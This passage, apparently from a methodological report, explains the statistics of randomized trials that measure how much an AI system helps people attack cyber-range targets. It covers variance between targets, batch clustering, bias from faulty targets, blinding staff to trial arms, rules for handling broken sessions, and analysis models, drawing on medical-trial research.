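Suppose half of the targets are easy, with a 50 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent success rate, so the average is 30 per cent. A yes-or-no outcome with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 on the easy targets and 0.09 on the hard ones, or 0.17 on average. The difference between the two kinds of target adds 0.2², or 0.04, because each success rate is 0.2 away from the average. The total is 0.21, the same as if every target had a 30 per cent success rate.

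This works for any mixture. If q is the success rate on a randomly drawn target and its average is p, then:

average of q(1 − q) + variance of q = p(1 − p)

Making the targets more different increases the second term and reduces the first by the same amount. Differences can still change p, and therefore the uplift. If the researchers know which targets were easy, they can compare participants who attacked the same kind of target, which reduces the variance from 0.21 to 0.17.

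With a 30 per cent success rate in both arms, the standard error of the uplift is the square root of 0.21/78 + 0.21/79, or 7.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, about 14.3 points in each direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI. At that threshold, the measured uplift would have to exceed 20.5 points.

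### When participants share a batch

These calculations assume that participants' targets are independent of one another. They are not independent if ten people attack clones on the same slow server. How much precision the trial loses then depends on the number of sessions in each batch, m, and on the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same batch, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between batches.

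If each batch contains only one arm, the variance of the estimated uplift is multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of a batch's summed outcomes, which includes each person's own variance and that person's covariance with each of the m − 1 others. Each covariance is ρ times one person's variance, so the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. The methodology guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calls this factor the design effect.

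With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the margin grows from 14.3 to about 17.3 points. The trial's 157 participants then provide only as much information as 108 independent ones. With 30 per cent success, a ρ of 0.05 means that the batches' underlying success rates have a standard deviation of about ten points. A fault that blocks the last flag in one whole batch out of ten would produce a similar ρ, about 0.04. Researchers could easily end up with batches of ten, as Tularosa had up to ten people in a session, usually in the same condition.

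Uneven batches reduce a trial's precision further. A stroke study's plan, *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, adjusts for them with the factor 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1), where cv is the standard deviation of the batch sizes divided by their average. If cv is 0.5 in the imaginary trial, the margin is 18 points. Medical researchers allow for this when they plan trials. *Randomised controlled trial of a psychotherapeutic intervention to improve quality of life*, the protocol for a trial with about 11 patients per therapist, assumes a ρ of 0.05 and multiplies the sample size by 1.56.

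In *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, Kahan and Morris (2013) simulated trials of a therapy that had no effect, treated each therapist's patients as a batch, and tested what happens when the analysis ignores batches. A standard test should give a significant result in 5 per cent of such trials. When each therapist treated only one arm, it did so in 13.6 per cent of trials with a ρ of 0.05 and 21.5 per cent with a ρ of 0.10. When therapists took about 80 per cent of their patients from one arm, the rates were 7.8 and 11.1 per cent, so a schedule that only partly separates the arms can still produce too many false positives.

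### Putting both arms in every batch

If each batch has five people from each arm, a slow server lowers both averages by about the same amount and has little effect on the gap between them. The general factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρr, where r is the correlation between the arm assignments of two people in the same batch. Kahan and Morris explain that r is 1 when a batch contains only one arm and 0 when each person's assignment is independent. In a balanced batch, each AI-assisted participant makes the others slightly more likely to be unassisted, so r is −1/(m − 1) and the factor is 1 − ρ.

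The table applies this formula to the imaginary trial, with a ρ of 0.05.

| How the organisers fill the batches | Factor | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people from one arm | 1.45 | 17.3 points |
| Ten people, each assigned by a separate coin toss | 1 | 14.3 points |
| Five people from each arm | 0.95 | 14.0 points |
| One batch for each whole arm | about 4.9 | about 32 points |

Balancing doesn't remove all of the error caused by differences between batches, because a batch can affect the arms differently. For example, an overloaded server might slow down only the participants who run many tools at once. Suppose the true uplift varies between batches with a standard deviation of five points. With about 16 balanced batches, this variation widens the margin of error from 14.0 to 14.2 points, so nearly all of the benefit of balancing remains.

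In the last row, the researchers also can't calculate ρ from their own data, because each arm has only one batch, so they wouldn't know that the margin was 32 points. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* explains that when a treatment is given to only one group, nobody can tell how much results vary between groups, and no valid test of the treatment is possible.

### Missing measurements

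No published trial with human attackers appears to report how much of the variation in scores came from the targets. RAND's summary doesn't include this figure. Paskov and colleagues found that published uplift studies often leave out methodological details, sometimes for safety reasons. Three of the 16 studies they discussed with researchers were not expected to be published.

The usual design also makes it hard to measure how much the targets vary. If each participant attacks their own copy of the network, a low score could come from an unskilled participant or a faulty copy. Having several people attack the same copy would separate these causes, but the copy would have to be reset to a clean state for each person.

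*Cry Wolf* (2020) comes closest to measuring the effect of differences between targets. Its participants sorted security alerts into real attacks and false alarms. The share of people who classified each alert correctly was similar across treatment groups, which suggests that the same alerts were about equally hard for each group. But sorting an alert is a short task, and each person sorted many, so the results are weak evidence about networks that take hours to attack.

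The online version of SaikoCTF had six challenges, and IARPA's description of the data suggests that researchers could compare them. But SRI designed the challenges to test different reasoning errors, so differences between them wouldn't show how much supposedly identical targets vary.

For now, organisers have to take values of ρ from other fields. The education guide gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10. Of 45 values from surgical trials that Kahan and Morris cite, 42 per cent were above 0.05 and 16 per cent above 0.20. In the imaginary trial with single-arm batches of ten, the margin would be 15 points with a ρ of 0.01, 20 points with 0.10 and 24 points with 0.20. Sessions on one server may resemble each other more or less than patients of one surgeon do, so these values show only that guessing ρ is risky.

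A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ. The researchers in a back-pain trial first assumed a ρ of 0.05 between patients of the same physiotherapist. Their published *Correction* explains that after 40 patients had answered the follow-up questionnaire, they measured a value close to zero and replanned the trial with 0.01. If the 40 patients had been spread over ten physiotherapists, the estimate would have had a standard error of about 0.14, far too large to distinguish 0.01 from 0.05.

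Before a trial starts, staff could get a better estimate of ρ by running an AI agent on ten fresh clones from each of 20 batches. This would measure a small ρ with a standard error of about 0.03 and, based on the fees that Sperisen and colleagues paid, would probably cost less than $4,000. The estimate would apply to agents, which may recover from some faults better than people do and from others worse, but the test would still show which servers or builds gave unusual results.

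### Bias from faults

Suppose a fault blocks success completely and affects skilled and unskilled people equally often. The measured uplift is then:

p₁(1 − f₁) − p₀(1 − f₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates on working targets in the AI-assisted and unassisted arms, and f₁ and f₀ are the shares of sessions with a fault.

If the AI system has no effect and 30 per cent of each arm would succeed without faults, then faults that stop 10 per cent of AI-assisted sessions and 2 per cent of unassisted ones from succeeding lower the success rates to 27 and 29.4 per cent. The AI system then appears to reduce success by 2.4 percentage points. If the fault rates were swapped, it would appear to increase success by the same amount. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports the same reversal in simulated vaccine studies that missed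 infections more often in one group than in the other.

A bias of 2.4 points is small compared with one trial's margin of 14.3. But if researchers combine ten such trials, the margin falls to 4.5 points while the bias stays at 2.4.

Faults that are equally common in both groups also make a real uplift look smaller. If 90 per cent of AI-assisted and 30 per cent of unassisted participants would otherwise succeed, faults that prevent success in 10 per cent of sessions reduce the rates to 81 and 27 per cent, and the difference from 60 percentage points to 54. The ratio of the success rates is still three.

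In *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) derive the same result for medical trials that misclassify some patients. Their formulas also cover false successes, which a shortcut or leftover account can cause in a cyber trial. If one in ten people who would have failed succeeds this way, the rates become 91 and 37 per cent. The difference is again 54 points, but the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.5, so organisers can't avoid the problem by reporting only a ratio.

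Researchers who know the fault rate can reverse the calculation, for example by dividing 54 by 0.9. Cappelleri and Chambers' examples show that such corrections can be sensitive. In one, correcting a Viagra trial raised the difference in response rates from 34 to 41 percentage points, but raised the ratio from 3.5 to 18.8 because very few placebo patients still counted as responders. In another, the formula produced a negative number of patients. Trial organisers who know their fault rate only roughly should report the uncorrected result alongside the uplift at several plausible rates.

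### Why faults matter more near 100 per cent success

A fault in a target changes the result only for participants who would otherwise have succeeded. Faults in 10 per cent of sessions therefore lower the success rate by three percentage points in an arm where 30 per cent would have succeeded, and by ten points in an arm where everyone would have. If unassisted participants almost never succeed, faults barely lower their success rate, so the measured uplift shrinks by nearly the full drop in the assisted arm.

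The number of participants needed rises faster than the fault rate. To detect a difference between 40 and 20 per cent, a trial with 10 per cent faults needs about 17 per cent more people than one without faults. To detect a difference between 90 and 30 per cent, it needs 44 per cent more, although a difference that large takes relatively few people to detect. The medical study *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* similarly found that the smallest difference its trial could detect grew at an increasing rate as the software missed more of the outcomes it was meant to count.

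Shared faults are even more damaging. Suppose a fault blocks the last flag in one batch out of ten. If 30 per cent of people would succeed on a working target, ρ is 0.04 and the variance in that arm grows by a factor of 1.4. If 95 per cent would succeed, ρ is 0.66 and the factor is 6.9, because nearly everyone on a working target succeeds and most of the variation comes from the fault.

Faults can also make progress between AI systems look smaller than it is. If 90 per cent of people succeed with one system and 99 per cent with its successor, the failure rate falls tenfold, from 10 to 1 per cent. If faults caused 5 per cent of sessions to fail regardless of the system used, the measured failure rate would fall by only a little more than half, from 14.5 to 6 per cent.

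In RAND's retest, Claude Code solved every challenge, so if nobody had intervened when processes hung, any failures in the results would have come from technical faults. A fault rate that was acceptable in the 2025 trial may be too high for a trial of newer systems.

### Checking targets before assigning the arm

Staff can prevent many faults from affecting either arm by testing the target before anyone knows which arm the participant will be in. When the participant arrives, staff run the acceptance test and replace the target if it fails. The software reveals her assignment only after a target has passed. Replacing a target can't favour one arm, because staff decide to do it before they know the assignment.

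If 10 per cent of targets start with a fault and the test finds eight out of ten of them, about 2 per cent of participants in each arm still get a faulty target. A true uplift of 60 points is then measured as 58.8, compared with 54 without the test, so even an imperfect test is well worth running. However, it can't detect faults that arise later because of the arm a participant is in, such as a crash when an AI-assisted participant's scans use up the target's memory.

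### Hiding the arm from range staff

Staff who know which arm a participant is in may treat the sessions differently without intending to. Suppose one target in ten is faulty, and staff inspect the AI-assisted participants' targets more carefully because those results interest the sponsor most. If they repair eight out of ten faults in that arm and none in the other, the fault rates are 2 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without. If 30 per cent of participants in both arms succeed on working targets and none succeed on faulty ones, the trial shows a spurious uplift of 2.4 percentage points.

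The organisers can hide which arm a participant is in by identifying targets by number and managing access to the AI system separately. A colleague in the participant's room can pass on requests for help in a standard form, without mentioning the AI system.

Hiding which participants have AI assistance is harder when the batches are balanced. In a batch of two, anyone who learns that the first participant is AI-assisted knows the second isn't. In a batch of ten, staff can work out the last assignment if they have identified the other nine. Organisers can reduce this problem by assigning a whole batch in advance and keeping the list from the people who build, test and repair the targets.

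Staff may still recognise which arm a participant is in from unusually fast commands or 12 simultaneous scans. The organisers can ask staff to guess the arm after each session. Over 157 sessions, people guessing at random would rarely be right more than about 58 per cent of the time. A higher score would be a reason to check which participants received repairs, though it wouldn't prove that staff had treated the arms differently.

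### Rules for broken sessions

The organisers should write rules for faults before the first session. If the target fails before the participant has logged in, she can have a new clone and her full eight hours. If a service stops later, staff can restart it and give back the lost minutes, provided that a monitoring script detected the fault and the participant did not cause it. Giving her a new clone and another eight hours would be too generous, because she already knows the network. If the session can't continue, the score she has already earned should count.

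These rules need a trigger that works equally well in both arms, and participants' complaints do not meet that requirement. Suppose the AI system has no effect, each arm has 100 people, and ten targets in each arm are broken. In both arms, 30 per cent of participants with working targets succeed. AI-assisted participants report eight of their ten faults because the AI system recognises the error messages, while unassisted participants report only two. The organisers confirm every report and exclude those sessions.

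| | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 27 | 27 |
| Sessions excluded after a report | 8 | 2 |
| Sessions remaining | 92 | 98 |
| Success rate after exclusions | 29.3% | 27.6% |

Without exclusions, both arms have a success rate of 27 per cent and the measured uplift is correctly zero. Excluding only genuine faults creates a false uplift of 1.8 points. If 90 per cent of people succeeded on working targets, the same exclusions would create one of 5.4 points.

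The bias can be larger if the organisers accept complaints without checking them. People usually complain when they are stuck, so excluding them mainly removes failures. If both arms have a 30 per cent success rate, but 14 AI-assisted and seven unassisted participants wrongly blame a working target for their failure, excluding all 21 from the analysis raises the rate to 34.9 per cent with AI and 32.3 per cent without it.

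The organisers should therefore keep everyone in the main analysis, in the arm they were assigned to. *Post-randomisation exclusions* (Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues, 2002) reports that most clinical researchers and statisticians favour this approach, and discusses when exceptions are legitimate. The analysis plan for the *Lessening Organ Dysfunction With Vitamin C (LOVIT) Trial* leaves out patients who withdraw consent for the use of their follow-up data. It also allows patients who joined by mistake to be left out, but only if evidence of the mistake existed when they were assigned, they did not receive the treatment, nobody has revealed their arm, and two committee members who don't know the arm agree.

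A cyber trial could use almost the same conditions for targets that were already broken. Two reviewers who can't see which arm the participant was in would decide from the logs before the participant's first login whether the target met its specification. This wouldn't cover faults that begin during the session, because by then the AI system may have influenced what happened.

*Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical trial with an equipment problem much like a difference between servers. The trial tested an antibiotic in young people with HIV and lung disease. After enrolment, the researchers discovered that clinics in one country had used different models of height gauge, which affected the lung-function scores that decided who could join. When they recalculated the scores, they found that 11 of the 347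 participants should not have been admitted. The estimated effect on the lung-function scale was 0.06 in the main analysis, which included those 11, and 0.07 without them.

Rehman and colleagues recommend deciding how to count broken sessions before finalising the analysis plan, and reporting the result under the opposite choice as a check. The check may not always support the main result. If eight of the imaginary trial's 78 AI-assisted sessions broke, counting them all as successes instead of failures would raise that arm's success rate by about ten percentage points. The organisers would then have to report that their conclusion depended on the broken sessions.

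### Including targets and batches in the analysis

For a trial with both arms in every batch, the researchers can use a simple model:

y = b + t + βx + e

In this model, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, b is the average for the participant's batch, t is the difference for the target variant she attacked, and x is 1 if she had the AI system. The estimate of β is the uplift, and e is everything the other terms don't explain, including her skill and any peculiarity of her copy. The model compares people within the same batch and adjusts for differences in difficulty between variants. With a single target, t drops out. The researchers should calculate the margin in a way that doesn't assume equal variances in both arms, because a success rate of 90 per cent has a much smaller variance than one of 30 per cent.

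Few trials have enough participants to compare uplift between variants precisely, so this comparison belongs in a secondary analysis. Kahan and Morris recommend treating differences in effect between batches the same way.

When each batch contains only one arm, the model can't separate b from β. The researchers can then average the scores in each batch and compare the averages, but 16 batches give them only 16 numbers, eight per arm. Estimating the variation between so few batches adds uncertainty, which widens the margin from 17.3 to about 18.9 points.

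More complicated models can underestimate this uncertainty. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviews 99 medical trials that assigned whole groups to an arm, and classifies 64 as at risk of too many false positives. Most of the 64 analysed individual patients from fewer than 40 groups without correcting for the small number of groups. Forty is a rule of thumb, but few uplift trials are likely to have that many batches.

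In Kahan and Morris's simulations, analyses that accounted for the therapists had a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, even when each therapist treated patients in only one arm. Researchers running an uplift trial should therefore include in the analysis every batch they used to assign people, without first testing whether ρ is significant, because a small trial can easily miss a correlation large enough to matter. They can leave out a grouping that played no part in the assignment and affects both arms equally, although including it may make the estimate more precise if its effect is strong.

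Analysts should not adjust for effects of the AI system. If assisted participants run more tools and crash more servers, a model that adjusts for crashes compares the assisted participants who crashed a server with the few unassisted participants who also did, and no longer measures the full effect of having the AI. The model should include the server and day that the organisers planned for each session, and leave out the memory the session used, the number of crashes and the repairs that staff made.
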